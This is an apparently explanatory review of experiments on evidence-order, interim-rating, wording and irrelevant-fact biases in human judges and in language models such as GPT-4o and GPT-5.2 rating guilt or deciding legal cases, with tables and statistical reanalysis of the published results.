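Research on the evaluation bias began with advertisements. In *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) showed students pairs of adverts, one with a pleasant image and one with an unpleasant image, and asked them to rate how the second made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9. Sometimes the students also rated the first. In the clearest experiment, an unpleasant advert after a pleasant one scored 4.36 when the students had only looked at the first advert, and 3.81 when they had rated it. For a pleasant advert after an unpleasant one, rating the first raised the score from 5.60 to 6.63. Each of the 20 students saw the same pairs under both conditions, so differences between people can't explain the change.

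*The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) later reported the effect outside the laboratory, in four experiments using opinion surveys with 868 people from 84 organisations.

The evidence from legal cases is less consistent. In their theft case, Engel and colleagues asked about half the participants which verdict they leaned towards after seeing half the evidence. The evaluation bias should have made these participants show more recency than the others, but they did not in either experiment. In Qiao and Lagnado's study, participants who judged after each set of evidence had also given an interim opinion, and the order of the sets did not significantly affect their final one. The order also had no significant effect in a second experiment, where participants judged every item in the first set and then saw the second set all at once.

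The designs differ in ways that could matter. For example, Engel and colleagues asked for a choice between two verdicts instead of a rating. Still, the recency effect has appeared in many more legal experiments than the evaluation bias has, so a court should treat the recency effect as better established.

#### The second time round

The first session of the classroom experiment in Poland reproduced both the recency effect and the evaluation bias. Three weeks later, the students rated the same six cases with the names changed and with either the order of evidence or the rating procedure switched. The recency effect appeared again (p = .04), but the evaluation bias did not (p = .9).

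Many students said they recognised the cases. Students who had rated Mateusz S. three weeks earlier already had an opinion of him, even when the interim question was left out. Familiarity may also have changed how the students reasoned. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017), in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, found that people's judgments become easier to describe with ordinary probability theory as they get used to a task. Either explanation could be right, and neither rules out that the evaluation bias is simply fragile.

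### Why an early judgment might change a later one

White, Pothos and Busemeyer predicted the evaluation bias from a theory that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics. They do not claim that the brain itself works by quantum physics. In this theory, a person can be undecided in a way that only her answer resolves, so answering changes her state of mind.

The geometry is simple. Draw two lines at right angles, one for "guilty" and one for "innocent", and let an arrow stand for the juror's state of mind. If θ is the angle between the arrow and the guilty line,

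P(she answers "guilty") = cos² θ

As an invented example, suppose the incriminating half leaves the arrow 20° from the guilty line, on the side away from the innocent line, and the exonerating half then turns it 50° towards innocence. If nobody asks for her verdict between the two halves, the arrow ends up 30° from the guilty line, and the probability of a guilty answer is cos² 30°, or 75%. If someone does ask, she will probably say "guilty", and that answer moves the arrow onto the guilty line. The same 50° turn then leaves it 50° from the line, and the probability of a guilty answer at the end is cos² 50°, or 41%.

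The example works only because of where the arrow started. If it had started 20° from the guilty line on the near side, already leaning towards innocence, the final probability would have been 12% without the question and 41% with it, the reverse of the evaluation bias. The effect therefore does not follow from the quantum rules alone. White and colleagues also needed an assumption, which they consider natural, about which way the second stimulus turns the arrow.

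Anchoring would not explain the evaluation bias, because it works in the opposite direction. A juror anchored on the high guilt rating she has just written down should give a higher final rating, not a lower one. White and colleagues also tested whether seeing a number might push the next rating away from it by contrast. They showed some participants a random rating of the first advert, supposedly from another person, and it had practically no correlation with the participants' own ratings of the second.

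In coherence accounts, people adjust how they interpret the evidence until it agrees with the conclusion they are reaching. This too would most naturally make an early verdict persist. Carlson and Russo found in 2001 that mock jurors who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence in its favour. But Engel and colleagues note that a drive for coherence could also produce recency, if people pay most attention to the latest evidence and interpret the rest to fit it. Because coherence accounts can explain either result, they are difficult to test by varying the order of evidence.

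In Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, which uses no quantum rules, people revise a running opinion once for each judgment they are asked to make. White and colleagues concluded in 2014 that this model could not predict the evaluation bias, but the 2020 study applied it differently and found that both it and the quantum model broadly matched the survey results. So the evaluation bias, where it occurs, is not evidence for the quantum theory in particular.

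Interim questions can also have the opposite effect. In a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos on a hypothetical crime, people who were asked for more judgments along the way were less likely to abandon their first belief about the suspect.

### Do the two effects share a cause?

If quantum-like thinking caused both effects, cases with a large order effect should also have a large evaluation bias. Wojciechowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 (p = .03) between the two across six cases, with one data point per case. They call this result preliminary.

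Their measures also overlap. Let D be a case's order gap with an interim rating and S its gap without one. In the invented table above, D is 0.20 and S is 0.08. The researchers' measure of the evaluation bias, the average push towards the later evidence, works out as

evaluation bias = (D − S) / 2

which is 0.06 in the example. For the order effect they used D on its own. D therefore appears in both measures, and they will tend to rise and fall together whatever is going on in people's minds. If D and S were unrelated across cases and varied equally, the expected correlation would be about 0.71. A result of 0.84 from six cases is hardly different from that.

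Two other results fit this reading. When the researchers measured the order effect over all the ratings, which mostly removes the overlap, the correlation weakened and was no longer significant. In the second classroom session, the correlation reached 0.96 even though there was no evaluation bias on average. The two effects may still have a common cause, but these data provide almost no evidence of one.

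### Using these results as a baseline

The judges' average shift of 0.14 comes from six short summaries that the researchers selected because they expected them to produce these biases. Wojciechowski and colleagues say they wanted to show that the biases can occur in legal professionals, and they make no claim about how common the biases are in other cases. Real files rarely divide into one half for the prosecution and one for the defence. Before the trial, a Polish judge also reads a file that the prosecutor prepared, so she probably begins with an impression of guilt that nobody in the experiment had. During the trial she may hear evidence for months, question witnesses and vote with others on the verdict, and nobody knows whether this shrinks the order effect.

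The numbers are more useful for comparing people and language models on identical material, which is possible because Bessis and colleagues gave language models the same six cases. Even then, the comparison should go case by case. If a model shifted by 0.14 on Artur P., it would be doing worse than the people in the experiment, whose ratings did not move at all, but the same shift on Mateusz S. would be about half the human shift.

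## The evidence-order and early-verdict tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis and colleagues gave the six Polish cases to fixed versions of two OpenAI language models, the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2. As Wojciechowski and colleagues had done with people, they varied which half of the evidence came last and whether they asked for a rating of the defendant's guilt halfway through. A native Polish speaker on the team translated the cases into English. Three of the five researchers on Bessis's team had also worked on the human experiment.

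### What the models received

Each trial combined one case, one order of evidence and one rating procedure, all chosen at random. The researchers ran 720 trials for each model and each set of instructions, to match the 715 final ratings given by 120 people in Poland. Each trial ran separately, so one defendant's rating could not influence the next. The temperature was 1, OpenAI's default, and the researchers repeated the basic test at 0.2.

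As an example of a trial, here is a shortened version of the case of Mateusz S., which produced the largest order effect in people.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Accusation | On 13 June 2014 Mateusz S. illegally possessed 0.43 grams of amphetamine. |
| Incriminating half | Police searched him and found a white and yellow substance in a paper bundle. Their field tester showed that it was most likely amphetamine. He admitted the offence and said he had paid 30 zlotys to a man he knew only as "Hary", because he wanted to try the drug. |
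| Exonerating half | A police laboratory tested the substance and did not find amphetamine. It found α-PVP salt and caffeine, which were not on the list of controlled substances. |

After the last part, the researchers asked the model to rate the probability that Mateusz S. committed the alleged crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and to reply with only the rating. In the trials with an interim rating, they also asked this question after the first half of the evidence and left the model's first answer in the context.

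About half the trials swapped the two halves of the evidence, so the model processed the laboratory result first and the field test and confession last.

The conditions for people and models were similar but not identical. The Polish participants read the cases in Polish and rated all six from one booklet, so an earlier case could affect how they rated a later one. The models, unlike the judges, also received OpenAI's standard opening line, "You are a helpful assistant".

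### The effect of evidence order

These are the average final ratings.

| | Exonerating half last, one rating | Exonerating half last, interim rating | Incriminating half last, one rating | Incriminating half last, interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| Humans | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

Subtracting the averages with the exonerating half last from those with the incriminating half last gives the order effect.

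| | With one rating | With an interim rating | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Humans | 0.84 | 1.77 | 1.3 |

All six differences are recency effects. The overall effect was statistically significant for both models (p < .001). GPT-4o shifted slightly more than the judges in the Polish sample (1.3 points on average) and less than the lay people (1.9). GPT-5.2 shifted less than any human group, including the defence attorneys (0.7).

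These are raw averages, and the mix of cases varies between them. Random assignment gave GPT-5.2, for example, 198 trials in one combination of order and procedure and 172 in another, and some combinations may have received a few more of the strong cases than others. Ratings differed so much across the six cases that an uneven mix could easily change the difference between two averages by a quarter of a point.

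GPT-4o's shifts are far too large for an uneven mix to matter. But an uneven mix could by itself produce a shift of about 0.23, the figure for GPT-5.2 with a single rating, and the published tests don't examine that figure separately. The evidence for any order effect in GPT-5.2 comes mainly from the trials with an interim rating and the trials with other instructions, where the effect appeared again. Someone who gave GPT-5.2 a complete file and asked once might see very little order effect.

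The repeat at low temperature is also more informative about GPT-4o than about GPT-5.2. Judging by how much of the variation in GPT-4o's average ratings comes from order, the correlation between those averages at the two temperatures would have been about 0.94 if the order effect had disappeared at a temperature of 0.2. The actual correlation was 0.996. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives about 0.996, above the actual 0.989, so the correlation can't show whether its order effect survived.

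A clerk would probably not notice GPT-5.2's order effect by trying both arrangements once. The published statistics imply that its ratings of the same case under the same procedure have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, which is more than the shift of 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift d when single runs have a standard deviation s, a tester needs roughly

n = 16 × s² / d²

runs in each order, at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 40 runs for GPT-5.2. For GPT-4o, with a shift of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of about 1, seven or eight would do.

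### The effect of an interim rating

Subtracting the averages without an interim rating from those with one gives the effect of being asked early.

| | Exonerating half last | Incriminating half last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |
| Humans | −0.54 | +0.39 |

People showed the evaluation bias, in which giving an early rating shifted their final rating in opposite directions depending on the order of the evidence, while GPT-4o's final rating rose in both orders. Bessis and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern a measurement bias, because taking a measurement raises the result whichever evidence comes last. A judge who asked GPT-4o for a provisional view halfway through a file would, on average, have made its final view worse for the defendant in either order.

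GPT-5.2 fits neither description neatly. Its rating rose when the incriminating half came last and barely changed otherwise.

The human and GPT-4o patterns are more alike than they look. Let a be the effect of an interim rating when the exonerating half comes last, and b the effect when the incriminating half does. Each pair of numbers then splits into two components:

general rise = (a + b) / 2

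push towards the later evidence = (b − a) / 2

| | General rise | Push towards the later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Humans | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The human study used the push to measure evaluation bias, and both models show some of this bias. GPT-4o stands out because it also shows a general rise of a full point.

The statistical tests support this reading. The effect of the interim rating, averaged over both orders, differed clearly between GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people (p < .001). How much that effect depended on order did not differ detectably (p = .35 for the three-way interaction between order, procedure and type of subject). The data therefore show that an interim rating raised GPT-4o's ratings in a way that it didn't raise people's, but not that the models are less prone than people to the human evaluation bias.

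A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the push is equal. The joint analysis assumed that each case raises or lowers everyone's ratings by the same amount, but people and models may well disagree about which defendants look guilty. Such disagreement would add unexplained variation, making a real difference harder to detect.

The raw averages probably understate the push in the models. The researchers' own test of it held the cases constant, and one can work back from the result. For a single comparison, the F statistic is the square of the estimate divided by its standard error, so

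estimate = √F × standard error

For GPT-5.2, F was 39.83, and the standard errors published elsewhere in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.09 here. Together, these put the difference between b and a at about 0.6 points, compared with 0.37 in the raw averages. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 1.0 instead of 0.57. Halving these differences gives a push of 0.3 for GPT-5.2 and 0.5 for GPT-4o, about the same as in people. If GPT-5.2's general rise is as small as it looks, an interim rating slightly lowers its final rating when the exonerating half of the evidence comes last, which would be a weaker version of the human pattern.

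#### Why would asking raise the rating?

Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be anchoring on its own earlier answer, which remains in the context. That explains only half the result. When the incriminating half comes first, the interim rating is presumably high, and anchoring would keep the final rating up, as happened. When the exonerating half comes first, the interim rating is presumably low, so anchoring should pull the final rating down, but it rose by 1.27 points.

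Another possibility is that the question itself matters. Asking it twice puts the defendant's name next to the alleged crime one more time and repeats the words "definitely guilty". This is only a guess, since it repeats "definitely innocent" too. Any interruption between the two halves might also have the same effect, because it separates the later evidence from the rest of the file.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the only interim question was about guilt. The researchers propose a control that asks the model a neutral question halfway through. If the rise persisted after a question about the date of the offence, the opinion would not be the cause. Judges could avoid the problem by not asking for an early opinion about guilt, if that is the cause. But if any interruption causes the rise, the problem would affect every conversation in which a judge uploads documents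 one at a time and asks about each.

### Telling the model to be careful

The basic instructions closely followed those for the Polish participants. To test whether better instructions would help, Bessis and colleagues wrote three alternatives based on OpenAI's advice about writing prompts and ran another 720 trials of each on both models. In "Legal expert", they told the model to act as one and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. In "Meticulous", they told it to take its time and reason thoroughly. In "Justify", they also told it to be ready to defend its rating with specific elements of the case.

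The table shows how the order effect changed from its size under the basic instructions. A minus sign is an improvement.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (p = .075) | +0.03 (p = .62) |
| Meticulous | −0.32 (p = .003) | +0.07 (p = .28) |
| Justify | −0.16 (p = .12) | +0.39 (p < .0001) |

The "Meticulous" instructions reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. The "Justify" instructions roughly doubled GPT-5.2's order effect. Both models still had a significant order effect under every set of instructions.

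None of the alternative instructions reliably changed GPT-4o's measurement bias. For GPT-5.2, "legal expert" increased the general rise from an interim rating by 0.16 points (p = .018) and "justify" increased it by 0.23 (p < .001), while "meticulous" made no reliable difference. The "legal expert" result is weak because the researchers made nine such comparisons with the basic instructions, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about .006. The two large changes in the order effect would meet that threshold.

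The "justify" result is awkward for courts because judges have to give reasons and would naturally tell a tool to be ready to justify its answers. An office that tested GPT-5.2 under neutral instructions and then added a line about justification could have doubled the order effect without knowing it. The size of the effect depends on both the model and its instructions, so a vendor who edits the system prompt changes what the court tested.

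Bessis and colleagues note that they tried three of an unlimited number of possible prompts, one at a time, and that others might work.

### No room to reason

These prompts were also unlikely to have much effect because the researchers forbade any text except the rating. A language model can work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps, which become part of the text from which it computes the answer. A model told to reason thoroughly could not write out those steps, and a model told to be ready to justify its rating was never asked to do so.

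Newer models can also generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. In GPT-5.2, a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default is "none", and the model returns an error if the temperature is set with any other reasoning effort. Bessis and colleagues don't discuss reasoning effort, but they set the temperature and left every other setting at its default, so their runs must have used no hidden reasoning.

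The experiment therefore measured something close to a snap judgment. At this setting, OpenAI recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering, but the test didn't allow that. A prosecutor who asked GPT-5.2 for a memo with full reasoning switched on might see a smaller or larger order effect. Reasoning doesn't guarantee stability, however, since the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment wrote out an analysis first and still gave contradictory answers on repeated runs.

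The researchers left out written reasoning because step-by-step instructions make a model form intermediate views, and the experiment was testing the effect of such views. This is a good reason in the trials with an interim rating, but it is less convincing in the trials with a single rating. Those trials had no interim question to confound the results, so the researchers could have tested evidence order both with and without written reasoning.

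### Six cases, many runs

The thousands of ratings provide a lot of evidence about these six cases. More runs reduce the random variation in each case's average, but they add no evidence about other cases. If all six cases had shifted in the same direction, a sign test that treats each case as one observation would give p = .03, whereas counting every run gives p < .001.

An average shift of 0.6 points could mean 0.6 in every case, or 3.6 in one case and nothing in the other five. A uniform shift would matter for any defendant close to the threshold. If the shift were concentrated in a few cases, most files would be safe but those few would be at serious risk, and a court would want to know what they had in common. Bessis and colleagues plotted the results for each case but did not test whether the models' order effects differed between cases. They have published the data, so someone else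 could test this.

The confusion about dates that may have enlarged the human order effect for Mateusz S. could also affect models. In at least two other cases, the exonerating half also describes later events. Jakub P.'s accuser withdrew his accusation when police questioned him a second time, and Krzysztof B. gave his account of who was driving after police had charged him. These files run in chronological order when the exonerating half comes last. When the halves are swapped, Jakub P.'s file presents the withdrawal before the accusation, and a reader can tell only from the word "again" that the withdrawal came later.

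A model that mixed up the sequence might treat the accusation as the witness's most recent statement. Documents in real files are usually all dated, so the order effect could be smaller in practice than in the experiment. It could also be larger, because a real file is hundreds of times longer and gives a model far more chances to mix up the sequence.

Swapping the halves also changes how far each one is from the question. The researchers note that their design can't distinguish whether the model gives more weight to evidence because it comes after other evidence or because it is near the end of the text, and they suggest adding filler text to test this. A clerk with a two-document file has the same problem under either explanation, but the difference matters in a longer file. If the model gives more weight to text near the question, twenty pages of routine attachments at the end could weaken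 the effect of whichever statement came before them.

### From a rating to a decision

The experiment didn't ask the models whether to charge or convict, and a rating doesn't translate directly into either decision. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* collected 2,304 responses from language models acting as jurors. The models rated the probability of guilt higher than people did, at 63.56 against 58.82 out of 100, but returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, against 49% for people. So a model whose guilt rating rises by a point may not convict more often. A small change in the rating could also coincide with a large change in verdicts if many cases lie near the point where the model switches between verdicts.

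Judging by its ratings, GPT-4o should not have been trusted with the question it was asked. Its average rose from 3.54 in the most lenient combination (exonerating half last, one rating) to 6.04 in the harshest (incriminating half last, interim rating), a difference of 2.5 points on a scale with a range of nine, even though the evidence was the same. The widest gap was 1.77 for people and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. If a prosecutor had charged every case that GPT-4o rated 5 or higher, the order of the evidence and the timing of the questions would have been enough to determine whether an average case was charged.

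A supporter of decision support could fairly reply that GPT-5.2 did better than the judges. On the same cases, its order effect was about a third of theirs. If the choice were between a judge alone and GPT-5.2 alone, and order effects were the only concern, the model would win on this evidence. (Whether its ratings were correct is another question, which the experiment didn't address.)

A judge who consults the model has a different problem, because both give too much weight to the evidence they read last. Suppose a clerk has put the incriminating statements at the end of a file. The judge reads it and comes away a little too sure of guilt. She uploads the file in the same order, and the model's estimate of guilt is also a little too high, which looks like independent confirmation. If the model had leaned towards the earlier evidence, the two errors would have partly cancelled out, or the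 disagreement might have made her look again. The model's smaller bias still reinforces hers, although less than GPT-4o's would have.

### Does the newer model mark a trend?

The average order effect fell from 1.5 points in GPT-4o to 0.4 in GPT-5.2, and the general rise from an interim rating fell from 1.0 to 0.1. Results from two models are not enough to predict that both effects will disappear in the next generation.

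Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's newer models handle probabilities more coherently. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, 2026), co-written by two of the researchers from the GPT-4o experiment, reports a test of GPT-5 on a task in which people often break the rules of probability. One such error is to rate "he stole the phone with an accomplice" as more probable than "he stole the phone", although the first can't be true without the second. GPT-5 made some errors of this kind, but never the extreme version of rating the combination as more probable than both of its parts. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite nearly always added up to 100%, while people's often did not.

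Coherence of this kind is different from order invariance. A model's probabilities could be perfectly consistent with one another in each reading order, yet change depending on whether it read the laboratory result or the confession last. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are also different models.

Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. The reduction in the order effect depends partly on the instructions, since "justify" brought GPT-5.2's effect back up to about 0.8 points, more than half the human figure. Training data may also have contributed. The human study, with English translations of all six cases, came out in 2025, and OpenAI gives GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. The model may therefore have been trained on the cases, along with a paper explaining that their order should make no difference. GPT-4o's version dates from May 2024, so its training data can't have included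 the study. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2's did, but this is a simpler explanation than a general improvement, and new cases could test it.

Both models are now old. OpenAI's developer guidance already covers a GPT-6.2 family, and the courts' own tools run on models from several companies. Bessis and colleagues have put their scripts and materials online, and a court or a vendor could easily run a full round of 720 short trials. Anyone who repeats the test should write new cases, with a date on every document, because future models may be trained on the published ones.

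## Changing the wording and adding facts the law ignores

Even if a judge fixes the order of the documents and never asks the model for an early opinion, its answer may still depend on how she words the question and on details in the file that should carry no weight. For example, a bail application may mention that the defendant's father is a surgeon, or a victim's statement may be moving without bearing on who committed the burglary. In a rewording test, researchers ask the model the same question in different words. In an excluded-fact test, they change one detail that the law tells the court to ignore and keep the rest of the file the same.

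### A matched pair of prompts

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) have a language model play a loan officer who may approve a mortgage refinancing only if the applicant's credit score is at least 680.

| Version | Credit score | Added passage | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 672 | The applicant's story of insecure housing and personal danger | Deny |
| Neutral | 672 | A passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden | Deny |

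Chun and Elkins keep the two passages within 10% of each other in length because a longer prompt might change the answer regardless of its content. They also include a third version with the score raised to 700, which the model should approve. A model that denied all three versions would be unaffected by the evidence as well as the story.

They score the pair by subtracting one approval rate from the other:

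drift = approval rate with the emotional story − approval rate with the neutral passage

If a model approved 3 of 20 runs with the story and 2 of 20 with the botanical garden (invented numbers), the drift would be 5 percentage points. They also pair up the runs and measure the share of pairs that end in different decisions, called the flip rate. Random variation also causes flips. A model that approved 10% of runs in both versions would have no drift, but 18% of the pairs would differ.

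### Rephrasing the question

Most legal research on wording concerns the meaning of contracts and statutes. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a disputed term. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case and "physically restrained" in a criminal case. The issue in the criminal case was whether threatening someone with a gun restrains them.

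In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much such answers depend on how the question is worded. They used 138 hypothetical insurance claims, each of which depended on whether a disputed word applied, such as whether a car's navigation system is an "accessory". They put every claim to 15 models in nine formats. Some asked whether the claimant was covered, some whether he was not covered, and some whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or was not covered. Two were multiple-choice questions with the options in opposite orders.

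All nine formats led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but it reached the same conclusion in every format for just five of the 138 claims.

That is less serious than it sounds, because on 120 claims only one or two of GPT-4's nine answers disagreed with the rest. About 18% of its answers differed from its own majority answer, compared with 32% across all the models. Four of the formats produced about two-thirds of the minority answers, while the plain yes-or-no question produced only 3%. One of the four asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered, which Purushothama and colleagues concede is hard for people too. A judge who asks a plain question would therefore avoid much of the disagreement, but not all of it, since the answers were unanimous for only a third of the items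 even without the four worst formats.

The test also exposed a fault that the other stability tests would miss. A program that always answered "yes" or picked option A would pass those tests. But here "yes" means that John is covered in some formats and not covered in others, so the program's answers would split five to four between "covered" and "not covered" on every claim. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 1B, a small model, split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims and said "yes" to the plain question every time, so it was probably answering "yes" regardless of the claim.

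Most of the 15 models were small, and the researchers judged each by the first word of its answer. They chose models with little further training after pretraining on huge amounts of text, because Newsom and others had argued that pretraining teaches models how words are ordinarily used. The results are good evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about current products that reason at length before answering.

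Jonathan Choi varied the wording much more finely in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. Purushothama and colleagues report that he generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five contract disputes and found that the models' answers were considerably sensitive to the wording, across several models and several ways of reading their answers.

#### One contract, several answers

One of the best-known disputes in this research is the Famiglios' divorce. Their prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favour using models to interpret contracts, put the question to an OpenAI model and found that it gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first" as the next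 word.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, asked a later version the same question and found that "first" was more than twice as probable as "second". The preference also depended on how the answer began. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as probable as "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as probable as "first".

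The probability at one blank is therefore not the probability of the conclusion. To get that, one has to add up all the phrasings k that the model might use:

P(second) = Σ_k P(phrasing k) × P(second | phrasing k)

If, for illustration, these two phrasings were the only ones and equally likely, the result would be ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅚, or about 58%. The case would look close, although each phrasing on its own suggests a fairly clear answer.

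Turning the question into multiple choice made the answers less stable. GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91% whichever date was listed there, and Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same. Claude 3 Opus, however, chose the second filing in both orders. Providers have replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also swapped the spouses' names, Mark and Jennie, which have no bearing on when a marriage ended for the purposes of a contract. The probability that GPT-4o immediately chose the second filing was 24% with one arrangement of the names and 47% with the other. For GPT-4 Turbo, the probabilities were 18% and 49%. The article's text and figures are inconsistent about which arrangement made the models more confident.

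#### Choosing the wording on purpose

The changes in wording so far have been accidental, but Purushothama and colleagues warn of deliberate "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords the question until the answer suits them. A prosecutor who wanted support for a charge could ask whether the evidence is sufficient, whether any element of the offence is missing, and whether a reasonable jury could convict, then keep the most helpful answer, which is the only one the defence would see. Because these questions differ in meaning as well as wording, each answer might be defensible.

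A model should sometimes change its answer when the wording changes. The ChatGPT model that recommended prosecution even from the defence's perspective, for example, should have responded to the change of perspective.

### Who the defendant is and which court is sitting

The largest test of facts the law ignores is *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which uses Chinese criminal cases. Hu, Xue and colleagues started with 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age, or whether the trial was broadcast online. They covered 65 characteristics with 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions. They told each model to act as a judge and pass sentence. They left out cases where the law makes the changed detail relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

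Across 15 models at a temperature of 0, changing a legally irrelevant detail altered the output in an average of more than 15% of documents. That figure includes some random variation, because the measure counts every change in output.

Hu and colleagues separated bias from scatter by comparing each document only with other versions of itself and looking for shifts in one direction. They used the logarithm of the sentence in months, so a coefficient of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. They ran this test on 96 values for each model. At a significance level of 10%, about ten of those would look significant by chance, but 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

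When gender made a statistically significant difference, the models generally treated women more leniently, as Zhang and colleagues had found with GPT-4 and only 11 judgments. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer sentences than urban ones. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten models, and the victim's age in only one. These counts show that the shifts are real but not how many months they add, since even a small shift can be significant with so many matched documents.

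The level of the court was one of the characteristics that produced the most bias. In one example, the same crime came before a primary, an intermediate or a higher people's court. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model trained on judgments may have learned that they pass longer sentences. But the model already had the facts of the crime, so adding months because of the court counts the crime's seriousness twice. Using the court's level to guess the sentence would be sensible if nothing else were known about the case.

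None of these models would have been a good guide to sentencing anyway. Their sentences differed from the courts' by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the models were much harsher than the courts. The measure doesn't show whether a sentence was too long or too short, but a prison term can't be more than 100% too short, so with an average of 219%, some must have been far too long.

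A more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. In this experiment, the more accurate models showed more biases, perhaps because they had learned more from real judgments, including the prejudices in them. Models with more erratic answers showed fewer biases, and the same models showed fewer at a higher temperature. This is probably not an improvement, because random variation in the answers can hide a bias without removing it.

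### Prestige and sympathy for victims

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on facts known to sway people, running each prompt ten times. The human figures come from earlier research on similar cases.

| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| The employer sued for discrimination was prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
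| The embezzler was a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |
| A classmate broke a student's iPad | Her moral character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |

The models gave less weight than people did to the expert's university and, in most cases, to the company's name, but they were more likely to judge a victim virtuous. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer to the embezzlement and expert-witness questions.

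Ten runs are too few when the answers vary this much. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million in damages. Its ten awards against the ordinary company totaled $243 million, an average of $24.3 million, so the $325 million award must have been against the prestigious one. Without that run, the prestigious company's average would be about $47 million, which is 1.9 times the ordinary company's instead of 3.1 times.

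Some of these facts may also be legally relevant. The doctor in the embezzlement case stole from patients, which a court could reasonably treat as a worse betrayal of trust than theft by a receptionist. A prestigious employer may pay higher salaries, so its employees may have lost more. Even a perfectly fair judge might therefore show some differences, and Liu treats any difference as bias.

### Emotional stories and clear rules

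The mortgage applicant comes from a much larger experiment, which had very different results. Chun and Elkins tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine cases they had written, three each about loans, appeals against university grades, and priority in an emergency department. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. Across more than 14,000 responses to cases that included an emotional or neutral passage, the average drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The most emotional stories had no more effect than the mildest.

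The decision flipped in 2.9% of the matched pairs, slightly more often against the applicant than in his favour. Random variation could easily explain that.

To test whether the models ignored the stories because the prompt included an instruction to do so, Chun and Elkins removed that instruction. The drift was +1.0. When they also deleted the rule against considering hardship and put the story among the facts of the case, the drift rose to +2.4, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this practically negligible because it is below their threshold of 3 points. But the interval extends well past that threshold, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that would matter.

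They contrast the models with people, using a measure called Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. If one rate is 50%, an h of 0.3 means the other is about 65%. Chun and Elkins cite human effects of 0.3 to 0.8 and report 0.003 for the models, a hundredth of the smallest human effect.

Nobody gave people the same nine cases. The closest human evidence comes from 48 studies of jurors whom a judge told to disregard inadmissible evidence. This comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the jurors had to put aside evidence that was relevant. An illegally recorded confession, for example, may be inadmissible and still be a good reason to think the defendant guilty, whereas a story about insecure housing is irrelevant to whether 672 is less than 680.

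When the evidence changed, the models changed their decision at least 97% of the time in the loan and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals, which required a judgment about documents. The lack of drift in those two appeals is less reassuring, because the models often failed to respond to good evidence too.

#### Immigration cases

Chun and Elkins added five immigration cases on subjects such as asylum deadlines and the residence requirement for citizenship. These are the closest the experiment comes to questions a court would decide. Over 14,183 responses, the drift was +0.8 points (interval +0.4 to +1.1), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

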